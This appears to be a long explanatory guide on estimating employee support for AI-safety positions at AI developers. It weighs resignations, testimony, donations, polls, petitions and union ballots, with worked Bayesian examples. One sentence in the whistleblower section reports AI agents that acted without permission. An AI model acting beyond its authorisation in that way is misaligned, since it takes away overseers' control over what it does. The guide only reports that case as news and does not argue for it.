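Casual claims about what colleagues think are usually guesses. Sometimes they rest on one employee's count of the people they know who hold a view, which makes them a scale-up survey with a single respondent. When Coxon resigned, an Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying." That may be true of the people in the chat, but such chats attract the more worried staff. The Irish Times also reports that some AI workers joked about losing count of how many such chats they belonged to. Someone in five of them may hear from the same 30 people in each and mistake them for the whole company.

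It helps to ask who the speaker works with. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). He said his personal estimate of the probability was more than 10% within the next decade, but he didn't specify who "we" were. He probably knows what his own researchers believe, but if he meant all of Anthropic, he was also speaking for recruiters and sales staff whom he may never have asked. In the invented company with 200 safety researchers, one of them could honestly report that most people around her agree, although only 32% of the staff do.

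It also matters how the speaker would know what colleagues think. Coxon wrote that those who build AI think it could "kill us all by the end of the decade". He had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, so he had met more of these people than most observers, but he gave no count. "Could" also covers both people who think the chance is 1% and people who think it is 90%. The writer Jasmine Sun was also guessing, but she was more careful about generalizing from one conversation to the whole industry. In an interview published by Qureshi, she described meeting a man who thought that superintelligent AIs deserved the future more than humans did, and added that she didn't think this belief was common within the labs.

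Polls taken at events can make claims about colleagues' views sound more scientific than they are. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety* complained that the organisers had invited people partly for their views, given them memos arguing for one position, polled them, and presented the result as agreement among the field's leaders. He roughly estimated that the people invited represented 30% of thinking in the field.

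A reporter who hears that "most people here agree" can ask how many colleagues the speaker talks to every week, how many of them have said they agree, and what exactly they agree with. Suppose the answer is nine out of 12. Even if those 12 were a random sample of a large workforce, support could be anywhere from about 43% to 95%. But the 12 are more likely to be the speaker's teammates and friends, so the reporter should put the same questions to people in other parts of the company.

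## Weighing resignations, testimony, donations and informal polls

Most of what outsiders hear from staff at AI developers comes from a few people who resign, testify, donate or post online. There is no count of how many employees had the chance to do the same, so the formulas for petitions and surveys don't apply. An observer can still weigh each act by asking how much more likely it would be if many employees shared the concern than if few did.

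### The likelihood ratio

Statisticians call the answer a *likelihood ratio*:

likelihood ratio = chance of the signal if support is wide / chance of the signal if support is narrow.

If the ratio is 1, the observer should ignore the signal, because it is equally likely whether support is wide or narrow. A ratio well above 1 is evidence of wide support, and a ratio well below 1 is evidence of narrow support. To update, she multiplies her earlier odds of wide support by the ratio.

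Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, and an observer thinks latent support is equally likely to be 10% or 40%. Each supporter has a 1 in 300 chance of resigning publicly over safety in a given year, and nobody else would do so. Then someone does. With 10% support there are 500 supporters, and the chance that at least one resigns publicly that year is 81%. With 40% support there are 2,000, and the chance is almost 100%. The likelihood ratio is about 1.2, so the observer's confidence in 40% support rises only from 50% to 55%.

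The resignation barely changes her estimate because a group of 500 worried employees is nearly as likely as a group of 2,000 to include at least one person with strong convictions and enough savings to quit.

Counting resignations would help estimate support if we knew how often supporters resign, but nobody does. At a company with 5,000 employees, if 1 in 300 supporters resigned publicly each year, 40% support would produce six or seven resignations a year, so a single one would suggest support closer to 10%. But we would also expect one resignation a year from 10% support and a rate of 1 in 500, or from 40% support and a rate of 1 in 2,000.

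Now suppose the observer picks ten employees at random, all ten answer honestly, and four agree with the position. That result is about 22 times as likely at 40% support as at 10%, so her confidence that support is 40% rises from 50% to 96%. She learns far more about the level of support from these ten answers than from a resignation that makes news around the world.

A resignation can also be strong evidence about matters other than employee support. If an engineer quits and says her team skipped a safety test, an investigator should take that claim seriously even if none of her colleagues share her wider views.

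### Resignations

A public resignation comes from someone who wants to leave, can afford to, and is willing to explain why. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026, at first decided only to leave, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. An employee who leaves over safety concerns but doesn't say so publicly looks the same as one who leaves for ordinary reasons.

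Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that one employee left Anthropic after four months, two months before his first shares would have vested. He still had equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, so he did not give up his whole stake in the industry. His sacrifice doesn't help show how many colleagues agreed with him.

His resignation is also weaker evidence of specific misconduct than the headlines might suggest. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported his view that Anthropic and its competitors are not acting responsibly. But he told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried instead that pressure to race could lead to corner-cutting.

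Before reading anything into departures, an observer needs to know how many people leave anyway. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reported estimates by Zeki, a data company that tracks research and engineering staff. In 2025, OpenAI hired 5.7 such people for each one who left, and Anthropic hired 22. Their technical workforces have been growing by about 97% and 152% a year. The two figures together give a rough departure rate:

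departures per 100 staff at the start of the year = percentage growth / (hires per departure − 1).

If growth in 2025 was typical, OpenAI lost about 21 people for every 100 it had at the start of the year, and Anthropic about seven. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, also found higher turnover at OpenAI, which had kept 67% of the people it hired over two years, compared with 80% at Anthropic (Fortune, 2025).

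Even at Anthropic's rate, the hypothetical company of 5,000 would lose about 350 people a year. If those who left had the same views as everyone else, 35 of them would agree with a position that had 10% support, and 140 would agree with one that had 40%, even if none of them left because of it. It is therefore easy to find a former employee who worries about AI, but that worry doesn't show why the person left.

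Most people leave for ordinary reasons. Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan about rivals' cash offers, low morale, frustration with Google's place in the AI race and the appeal of stock in companies that had not yet gone public. Those who leave in protest may object to different things. One Fortune story (2024) covered both Miles Brundage, who had faced problems over research he wanted to publish at OpenAI, and Suchir Balaji, whose departure over the company's use of copyrighted material is not evidence of support for slowing down.

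### The OpenAI safety departures of 2024

Sometimes far more people leave than normal turnover can explain. In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit OpenAI that April, estimated that the company's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had fallen from about 30 to about 16 (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). At the turnover rate calculated above for 2025, about six of the 30 would have left in a full year, but about 14 left in several months.

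Something had clearly gone wrong for the 14 people who left OpenAI. Jan Leike, who had helped lead one of its teams, wrote when he resigned that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". But the departures are weak evidence about the company as a whole. OpenAI had about 1,700 employees by October, according to Obsolete's *End of an Era*, so the 14 were less than 1% of the workforce.

The employees who left had also worked closely together, and both leaders of the main safety team had left in May. Kokotajlo didn't think the employees had coordinated their departures, but each one probably made the next more likely. He suspected that they shared his concerns, though he could not speak for all of them.

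Departures can also move support from one company to another. Judging by the list of names, at least five of the ten leavers Goldman named appear to have signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026, four of them as Anthropic employees. If many worried employees have moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, latent support has fallen at OpenAI and risen at Anthropic, which would help explain why Anthropic's signing rate is so much higher.

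### Testimony

On 5 October 2026, former employees of AI developers described a reckless culture to the New York City Council, while representatives of four companies stressed their companies' focus on safety, according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). This testimony does not show that staff are evenly divided.

*NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) reports that Council Speaker Julie Menin said she was pleased to have secured the whistleblowers. They included Coxon, Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind. The companies chose their own representatives, three of whom worked on policy, so neither group was a sample of employees. Lawmakers who look for critics among thousands of former staff will find some whether support is 10% or 40%, and a company will always send someone who defends it, so the likelihood ratio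 between those two levels of support is close to 1 for both groups.

Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI told the council that even a 1% chance of catastrophe would be unacceptable. Taken literally, that is a strong safety position, but she was speaking for her employer and would probably have given the same answer whatever her colleagues thought.

Testimony also goes out of date. KSAT called the former employees "recently departed", which fits Coxon but not Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI two and a half years earlier. OpenAI has grown so much since then that he can't have worked with most of its current staff.

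Witnesses are more useful for describing what they saw themselves than for speaking on behalf of thousands of colleagues. At a US Senate hearing in September 2024, Senator Richard Blumenthal told former insiders that they "saw firsthand how those companies dealt with safety issues" (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*).

The number of witnesses can also change while opinion stays the same. New York's council is considering a proposal to give whistleblowers part of the fines from companies that break the law. If it passes, more people may come forward because the money would offset some of the risk of speaking.

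Private interviews also make it less risky for employees to voice concerns. In 2024, the consultancy Gladstone AI published a report for the US State Department after speaking to more than 200 people, including staff at leading AI developers. Some of the developers' staff privately put the chance that an AI incident would have "global and irreversible effects" that year at between 4% and 20%. Gladstone warned that these estimates were informal and probably biased. The people interviewed also included government officials and outside experts, so the total can't be used to calculate the share of staff who were concerned. Even a share of the employees interviewed would require knowing how many answered the question and how many refused.

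### Whistleblower cases

The AI Whistleblower Initiative found that people raised most concerns internally first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, for instance, says he took his security warnings to OpenAI's board before the company fired him. The public mainly hears about cases that managers failed to settle, so the number of public cases depends on how companies handle complaints as well as on how many employees are worried.

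Suppose 40 employees raise safety concerns at each of two companies of the same size. At the first, managers resolve 38 of the concerns and the other two employees go public. At the second, managers resolve 20, five employees go public and 15 give up. The second company has more than twice as many public cases, although the same number of people were worried at both.

Fear can also reduce the number of cases. According to Dugan, in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*, OpenAI fired researchers for allegedly sharing information about AI agents that had acted without permission. Dwyer told the council that she didn't know whether this was the reason, and that OpenAI's policies protect employees who report safety concerns. Colleagues who believe the researchers were fired for sharing information may keep quiet, whatever the actual reason was.

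A company could publish how many safety concerns its staff raise internally each year. This count would be a better guide to the level of concern than the few cases in the news, though it would still leave out concerns from staff afraid to use the internal channels.

### Political donations

Donations leave a public record. In the US, federal candidates must report the name, employer and occupation of anyone who gives them more than $200 in an election cycle, so anyone can search the filings for a company's employees. Foreign nationals can't legally donate unless they are permanent residents. This excludes many employees at companies that hire internationally, and they shouldn't be counted when calculating the share of eligible employees who donated.

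How strongly a donation signals concern depends on the donor's wealth. A gift of $3,500, the most a person could give a federal candidate per election in 2025 and 2026, may be a sacrifice for a recruiter but hardly noticeable to a researcher with shares worth millions.

It can also be hard to tell what a donor supports. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a committee that backs Donald Trump. They may have wanted lighter regulation of AI, liked Trump's other policies or hoped for good relations with his government. Brockman's money for Leading the Future is clearer evidence of his opinion on AI regulation. Neither gift is evidence of what the rest of OpenAI's staff think. The $20 million that Anthropic gave in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards, isn't evidence of what Anthropic's staff think either, because the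 money came from the company.

Comparing donations to two similar candidates can help separate support for AI policy from party loyalty. Suppose 60 of a hypothetical company's 5,000 employees give to the sponsor of an AI safety bill, and 45 give to a candidate from the same party in a neighbouring district who has never mentioned AI. Most of the 60 would probably have donated anyway. Only the 15 extra donors are evidence of support for the bill, and a few of those may have given because they know the sponsor.

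### Polls on apps, social media and internal chat

Online polls are easy to run, but readers usually can't check who saw them or who voted. Suppose a researcher with 50,000 followers posts a poll for "AI lab employees only", and 500 of her followers qualify (invented numbers). If 100 of them vote, and just 0.6% of the other 49,500 followers vote anyway, the poll gets about 400 votes, roughly three-quarters of them from people who don't qualify. Some of these people may vote only to see the results, which the site hides from non-voters.

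Blind, an app where people discuss their employers anonymously, asks for a work email address at sign-up, but readers can't tell whether someone who posts about a company works there. An earlier Axios *Scoop* (2026), on job interviews at Anthropic, quoted a Blind user who had told an interviewer they would not be happy if the stock went to zero. "The interviewer didn't seem to like that answer," the user wrote. The user was a job candidate, so the post shouldn't be counted as staff opinion, but it is a useful hint about how Anthropic chooses its staff and which opinions those staff may think it wise to express.

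Everyone who votes in a poll on a company's internal chat works there, but colleagues can often see how each person voted. The number of people in a channel overstates how many saw the poll, because many never open the channel. Outsiders usually learn of these polls from leaked screenshots, and employees are more likely to leak a surprising result than a dull one. Anyone who receives a screenshot should ask how many people saw the poll, whether votes were anonymous and what other polls the channel has held.

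### Counting one person several times

The same few people often appear in different kinds of evidence. The table is based on the assumption that matching names on the July list belong to the same people.

| Person | Resigned from | Testified before | Signed in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | New York City Council, October 2026 | Yes, at Anthropic |
| William Saunders | OpenAI, early 2024 | US Senate subcommittee, September 2024 | Yes, at Anthropic |
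| Jan Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | – | Yes, at Anthropic |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, April 2024 | New York City Council, October 2026 | No longer at a developer |

The entries total four resignations, three appearances before lawmakers and three signatures, or ten signals from four people. Fortune (2024) listed Saunders and Kokotajlo among OpenAI's departures that May, and three months later they wrote a joint letter about a California AI bill. Kokotajlo was also Goldman's source for how many others had left.

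News coverage also makes one signal look like several. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* relies heavily on Coxon's posts on X and his interview with Axios, which amount to one source. KSAT and BNN Bloomberg ran the same Associated Press report on the New York hearing, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). If the observer in the first example read ten stories about a single resignation and treated each as a new signal, her confidence in 40% support would rise from 50% to 89%, when it should rise only to 55%.

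A claim can change as people repeat it, which makes one source look like two. Goldman wrote in Fortune that nearly half of OpenAI's long-term safety staff had left. Obsolete later cited that story as reporting that more than half had. Both statements go back to Kokotajlo's rough estimate that the staff had fallen from 30 to 16.

Coxon's colleagues Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who leads work at Anthropic on supervising advanced AI, publicly agreed with him, according to LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'*. Their support makes Coxon's account of opinion at Anthropic more credible. But both work on safety and had already signed in July, so they don't increase the number of known supporters.

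To avoid double counting, an observer can make a list with one row per person and record each signature, resignation, interview and donation there, along with its date, because people's views change. Brundage was among the first to sign the November 2023 letter calling for Sam Altman's return to OpenAI, but he left the company less than a year later. Obsolete also spoke to a signer of that letter who had changed their mind after learning more.

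Even signals from different people may not be independent. Within days of Coxon's resignation, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI said AI development needed to slow down. An employee who speaks up after that takes less risk than Coxon did, and may be responding to the same events.

### What silence means

An employee's silence is evidence of disagreement only to the extent that she would have spoken out if she agreed. Suppose 40% of a workforce supports a position (the numbers are invented). If speaking out is dangerous, perhaps 2% of supporters do so and nobody else does. The chance that a silent employee is a supporter is then 39.5%, so an observer learns almost nothing from her silence.

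If a trusted organiser has asked everyone to sign a safe, anonymous statement, perhaps 70% of supporters and 1% of non-supporters sign. The chance that someone who didn't sign is a supporter then falls to about 17%, so not signing is fairly good evidence of disagreement.

At most AI developers, an employee's silence is probably weak evidence about whether they agree with a criticism of their employer. Before May 2024, non-disparagement terms made silence from former OpenAI employees even less informative. Silence is more informative when the request is mild and the employer endorses it, provided the employee saw the request.

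At a company that hires people for their concern about AI, employees who think the danger is exaggerated may also prefer not to say so. So if nobody at Anthropic publicly disputes Coxon's warnings, that doesn't show that everyone there agrees with him.

### Signals against a safety position

Statements and career moves that seem to show narrow support should be weighed the same way. In the company of 5,000, suppose each employee who doesn't support the position has a 1 in 1,000 chance of publicly rejecting it in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 99% if support is 10%, and 95% if it is 40%. If the observer initially thought these two levels of support equally likely, hearing from one public sceptic should lower her confidence in 40% support from 50% to 49%.

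In 2024, Goldman named Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief scientist, among the prominent researchers who thought the safety community's focus on threats to humanity was overhyped. In 2026, Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI, signed the July letter and warned of unprecedented risks. Anyone who judged Meta's staff by their chief scientist would have concluded that they went from dismissing the danger to fearing it in two years.

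The employer's attitude also affects how much employees risk by rejecting safety concerns. Zuckerberg has complained about his rivals' talk of doom, so a Meta employee who does the same risks little. An Anthropic employee would risk more by saying the same thing, so the statement would be better evidence that the speaker meant it.

Job moves alone are not a reliable measure of employees' support for caution, because pay and hiring also affect where people go. Nolan reported that of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the past year, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. But Meta was offering a lot of cash, and Anthropic and OpenAI could offer shares that might soon be worth far more. A company that is hiring quickly will also attract people from everywhere, whatever they think of its safety policy.

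John Schulman left OpenAI for Anthropic in August 2024 and moved to the start-up Thinking Machines about six months later. He signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026, although an observer could have taken his move to Anthropic as support for caution and his departure as opposition to it. A move is better evidence of someone's views on safety when they take a large pay cut to make it, whether they are joining a more cautious company or a faster one.

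## Combining the evidence into one estimate and checking it

Two sources can be combined into one estimate of support only if they concern the same position, the same workforce and roughly the same period. For *Pacing the Frontier*, no second source seems to meet all three conditions, so the example below combines the petition with an invented survey.

Adding up counts from sources that don't measure the same thing gives a large number with no clear meaning. TechRadar reported that almost 1,000 employees of Google and OpenAI signed the February letter on military AI, and Willison quoted a total of 1,324 for the July letter. The two letters made different requests, and anyone who signed both would be counted twice, so the sum doesn't show that about 2,300 AI workers want limits on AI.

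### A worked example

On the first day, 350 people at OpenAI signed the letter. Suppose it had reached 30% to 80% of the staff, and that 20% to 40% of the supporters and 1% of the non-supporters it reached had signed. With these invented figures, the petition formula gives an estimate of support between 8% and 53%.

Suppose someone had surveyed all of OpenAI's staff that week, using the letter's request as the question, and got the same results as the invented survey of two small companies. With a 40% response rate and the same limits on support among staff who didn't respond, support among all staff would again be between 43% and 62.5%.

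If both sets of assumptions are true, support must lie within both ranges, so it is between 43% (the survey's lower bound) and 53% (the petition's upper bound).

This range is narrower than either of the originals, but it is more likely to be wrong because it depends on both sources' assumptions. It also requires some unknowns to be close to their limits. For support to be at least 43%, the letter can have reached at most about 36% of the staff, and at most about 25% of the supporters it reached can have signed. A narrow overlap may look precise when the two sources nearly contradict each other.

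### If the survey covers other people or asks something else

Suppose the survey had covered only research staff, who made up a quarter of the company (an invented share). The range of 43% to 62.5% would then apply only to them, and the other three-quarters could hold any view, so support across the whole company could be anywhere from 11% to 91%. Combining that with the petition's range would give 11% to 53%, so the survey would raise the petition's floor by only 3 points. The two original ranges would still overlap between 43% and 53%, but that overlap would no longer be an estimate for research staff or for the whole company.

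A similar problem arises if the survey and the petition cover different positions. If the survey had asked whether companies should slow down now, its range would describe support for a slowdown, while the petition's range would describe support for developing tools. The two ranges would still overlap from 43% to 53%, but the overlap would not estimate support for either position.

The estimate might still be usable if we assume that everyone who wants a slowdown now also supports developing the tools. Support for the tools would then be at least 43%. The assumption seems true of David Clyde, who signed the letter and wants a slowdown soon. It would be false for an employee who wants companies to slow down voluntarily but doesn't trust the government with the tools. Anyone who relies on this assumption should list it with the others.

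### When the ranges don't overlap

In the example with the matching survey, suppose the organisers' log shows that the letter had reached 70% of the staff. The highest level of support consistent with the petition would then fall to 20%, below the survey's minimum of 43%. No level of support would fit all the assumptions, so at least one of them must be false, and averaging the two ranges would hide this conflict.

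The next step is to relax one assumption at a time. Dropping the assumption about the silent staff isn't enough here, because the people who said in the survey that they agreed already make up 25% of the workforce. Lowering the assumed signing rate would work, since support could be 43% if just under 10% of the supporters who saw the letter had signed. Alternatively, some staff may have said they agreed because OpenAI had endorsed the letter.

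Ranges that overlap may still rest on false assumptions. If the letter had really reached 70% of the staff but nobody had kept a log, the original ranges would still have overlapped and nobody would have noticed the mistake.

### Using weights instead of limits

Hard limits treat a signing rate of 20% as possible and one of 19% as impossible, though hardly anyone believes that. A Bayesian model instead gives each value a weight according to how plausible it is. For each level of support *p*,

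weight of *p* after the evidence ∝ weight of *p* before × chance of the petition result given *p* × chance of the survey result given *p*.

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the final weights still have to be scaled to add up to 100%. The weight before the evidence is called the *prior*. The two chances are the same kind of quantity used in a likelihood ratio, but here there can be any number of levels of support.

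The table applies this to four levels of support at OpenAI and ignores insincere signatures. The second and third columns show what would have to be true at each level to produce 350 signatures and the survey's answers. The weights are invented, and a higher weight means the observer finds that explanation more plausible.

| Support | Share of all supporters who signed | Agreement among silent staff | Petition weight | Survey weight | Product |
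|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 11% | 8% | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 40% | 8% | 25% | 8 | 4 | 32 |
| 50% | 7% | 42% | 5 | 8 | 40 |
| 60% | 6% | 58% | 3 | 6 | 18 |

The products add up to 100, so if the observer started with equal weights for the four levels, she would now give 50% support a probability of 40% and 60% support a probability of 18%. The hard limits would have ruled out every level here except 50%.

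Multiplying the weights assumes that errors in the two sources have unrelated causes. If fear kept the same supporters from both signing the petition and answering the survey, multiplying would count one problem as two separate pieces of evidence and make the result seem more certain than it should.

### When the prior decides the answer

The next table repeats the calculation with different starting points. All the weights are again invented, and the petition weights stay the same throughout.

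| Prior weights for 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% | Survey weights | Chance that at least half agree, before | Chance that at least half agree, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1, 4, 8, 6 | 50% | 58% |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 (sceptical) | 1, 4, 8, 6 | 30% | 42% |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 (optimistic) | 1, 4, 8, 6 | 70% | 72% |
| Equal | 8, 6, 3, 1 | 50% | 12% |

The sceptic and the optimist start 40 points apart and are still 30 points apart after seeing the same evidence. The optimist could report that at least half of the staff probably agree, while the sceptic could report that fewer than half probably do. The observer in the last row thinks the silent staff mostly disagree, and this belief affects her estimate even more than her prior about overall support.

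Data from a larger company with the same percentages would not settle the disagreement, because neither source measures how willing supporters were to sign or what the silent staff think. Asking a random sample of the silent staff would help far more. Until someone does, anyone who publishes a Bayesian estimate should include a table like this, so that readers can see how much of the answer came from the prior assumptions.

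### Borrowing information from other companies

When there is little data about one company, data from others can help. Suppose random samples of staff at three companies answer the same question (all numbers are invented), and 48% of 400 people agree at A, 42% of 400 at B, and 70% of only 20 at C. Using 70% as the estimate for C relies too heavily on 20 answers, but giving all three companies the same estimate ignores real differences between them.

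*Partial pooling* moves each company's figure towards the shared average, and moves it further when the company has fewer answers. If true support typically differs from the shared average by about 10 points, the average is about 50%, the estimate for company C falls from 70% to 60%, and the estimates for companies A and B barely change.

The size of the typical difference is an assumption, since three companies are too few to measure it well. If it were 3 points, the estimate for C would be 48%, and if it were 30 points, the estimate would be 68%.

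Pooling makes sense when there is no particular reason to expect one company to differ from the rest, which is doubtful for signing rates. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that Sofia Liguori, a former DeepMind researcher, made public an employment contract that bans staff for life from disparaging the company. Liguori said she had found no other leading developer with such a restrictive clause. If the clause discouraged people from signing, a model that applied OpenAI's signing rate to DeepMind would underestimate support there.

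### How to report the estimate

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), a professional body for survey researchers, lists what its members must disclose when they release a result. The list in the latest version, *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), includes who paid for the research, the exact wording of the questions, the rules used to define the population, how people were recruited, the dates and the number of responses.

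Under the code, researchers who survey volunteers may give a measure of precision only if they explain in detail the model behind it and how they checked its assumptions. Otherwise they must state that the sample was not random and that they are giving no such measure. Petition signers are volunteers too, so a margin of error calculated from the number of signatures would be meaningless. The code also allows the words "poll" and "survey" only for data that come mainly from people, so a chatbot's guesses about how OpenAI's staff would answer can't be called either.

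A report on employee support needs seven entries, most of which have a close equivalent in the code. The example corrects the headline of Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*. The article itself explains that staff want tools that would make a slowdown possible if necessary, so only the headline is overstated. (The headline of Washenko (2026), in *AI company employees petition US government for regulation*, has a similar problem, since the letter doesn't ask for regulation.)

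| Entry | Closest AAPOR requirement | Corrected claim |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Exact wording | The US government should support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development |
| Workforce | Definition of the population | All staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, 16,040 people according to LinkedIn |
| Date | Dates of data collection | 28 July 2026 |
| Sources | Method and number of responses | 896 signatures on an open letter, counted by Andrew Trask |
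| Assumptions | Explanation of the model | Everyone who signed agrees with the request |
| Range | Precision of the results | 5.6% to 100% |
| Assumption that matters most | Limitations | A minimum signing rate among supporters would lower the ceiling, but nobody has measured one |

A fair headline would be "About 900 OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to back tools for slowing AI". If the reporter wants to mention the rest of the staff, she can add that at least 5.6% of the two workforces support the request and that the true share may be much higher.

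AAPOR also requires its members to correct factual distortions of their data, including those made by sponsors. Petition organisers aren't bound by this rule, but they could do the same when a headline misstates their request.

### Ballots as a check

A secret ballot is one of the best checks on an estimate of support, because everyone on a known list can vote and nobody can see how a colleague voted. A reader still needs to know the exact question and the turnout.

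The first such ballot at a leading AI developer may soon take place at Google DeepMind's London office. In May 2026, staff there asked the company to recognise two unions, and 98% backed the move in a vote, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. A company spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that there had been "no vote to unionize". Both statements can be true, because only DeepMind staff who already belonged to the Communication Workers Union had voted. The 98% therefore can't be used as an estimate for the whole office.

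DeepMind's leaders refused voluntary recognition but agreed to continue talks through the conciliation service ACAS, according to CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks*. On 12 November, the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report, says that about 1,000 staff in product-focused roles would be covered. Steinhorn put the number at 1,200 and wrote on 1 December that the vote was still to come.

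The result will be hard to interpret as a vote on AI safety. The campaign grew largely out of opposition to military uses of DeepMind's technology, and the organisers want staff to have the right to refuse such work. But the company argues that a union could negotiate only over matters such as hours and holiday pay. Unite the Union also asks for bargaining over pay, hours and holidays in its *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK*. An employee could vote yes for better pay, or vote no because she dislikes unions even though she opposes military contracts. The ballot would be even weaker evidence of support for pacing AI. One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that people in the US worry more about AI's threat to humanity than about military contracts.

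Turnout matters because the views of people who don't vote are unknown, like those of people who don't answer a survey. The organisers hope that more than half of the office will vote. Suppose 600 of the 1,200 do, and 330 of them vote yes. The union would win with 55% of the votes, but support across the office could be anywhere from 27.5% to 77.5%.

The British staff of Rockstar Games, which makes the Grand Theft Auto games, recently rejected a union recognition deal by 1,163 votes to 381 on a much higher turnout of 93.2%, according to GamesRadar+'s *Following GTA 6 release, Rockstar workers vote against union recognition deal*. Those figures imply that about 1,657 people were eligible. Support among them was therefore between 23%, if no non-voters supported the deal, and 30%, if all of them did. Few of the other methods give such a narrow range without assumptions about silent staff.

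The result applies only to that deal at that time. Engadget's *Workers at GTA 6 studio Rockstar Games vote overwhelmingly against union recognition* reported that Rockstar released Grand Theft Auto VI during the two-week ballot and had fired dozens of workers the year before, which the union called union-busting. The union also wants protections against AI, but the vote doesn't show that three-quarters of the staff oppose them.

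As with Brexit, comparing a ballot with a petition on the same question lets us estimate the signing rate. Suppose 400 eligible employees at a company sign a confidential petition for a union and 600 later vote for it. If nobody changed their mind and every supporter voted, about two-thirds of supporters signed. That rate would be a useful guide for other confidential petitions, though probably too high for a public letter.

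### Repeated surveys and forecasts

A survey that repeats the same question in the same way can measure a change in support even if it gets the level wrong. If worried staff are always more likely to answer, every result will be too high, but much of that error will cancel out when you compare two results. The comparison fails if something changes who answers, as a colleague's public resignation might.

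Small changes may also be due to chance. If 40% of 400 randomly chosen employees agree in March and 46% of another 400 agree in September, the 6-point difference has a margin of error of about 7 points. At fast-growing companies, the organisers should report results for long-serving staff and new arrivals separately, because hiring many worried people would otherwise look the same as persuading existing staff.

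An estimator can also test her assumptions by forecasting, before organisers publish a letter, how many people will sign it. Suppose she thinks support at OpenAI is between 43% and 53%, the letter will reach 40% to 60% of the staff, and 15% to 25% of the supporters it reaches will sign, along with 1% of the non-supporters it reaches. With 10,473 staff, she should expect between about 290 and 860 signatures. If only 100 people sign, at least one of her assumptions was wrong. If 500 sign, her forecast was right, but lower support and a higher signing rate could have produced the same number.

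One correct forecast therefore proves little, but a series of forecasts would show whether her ranges are too narrow. If she says she is 80% sure of each range, about eight in ten should contain the actual count. Separate forecasts for each company are a harder test than one total, because errors in opposite directions can't cancel out.

Written forecasts also make surprise easier to judge. If thezvi and others who were surprised by the July letter's support had written down how many signatures they expected, readers could see how far the actual count exceeded their forecasts.

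### Common errors and how to spot them

A reader can detect many mistakes without redoing any calculations.

| Error | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Exaggerating the position | The headline has a stronger verb than the letter, such as "slow" where the letter says "support" |
| Leaving out the denominator | A number of signers appears without the number of staff |
| Using the wrong denominator | The signers come from all of Google but the headcount covers only DeepMind |
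| Counting non-signers as opponents | "Only 4% signed" becomes "96% disagree" |
| Treating respondents as the whole staff | A survey result appears without the response rate |
| Giving a margin of error for volunteers | A petition, open survey or app poll has a "plus or minus" figure |
| Combining different positions | One total for "concerned employees" includes letters with different requests |
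| Counting people more than once | The same names appear in different sources, as when Sofia Liguori signs a letter, joins a union campaign and resigns |
| Using old evidence for current staff | The source has no date, or describes a company before it grew or lost many people |
| Hiding the assumptions | The estimate is a single figure, with no explanation of how silent staff were counted |
| Letting the prior decide | The author shows only one prior, or the estimate hardly changes when the data are removed |
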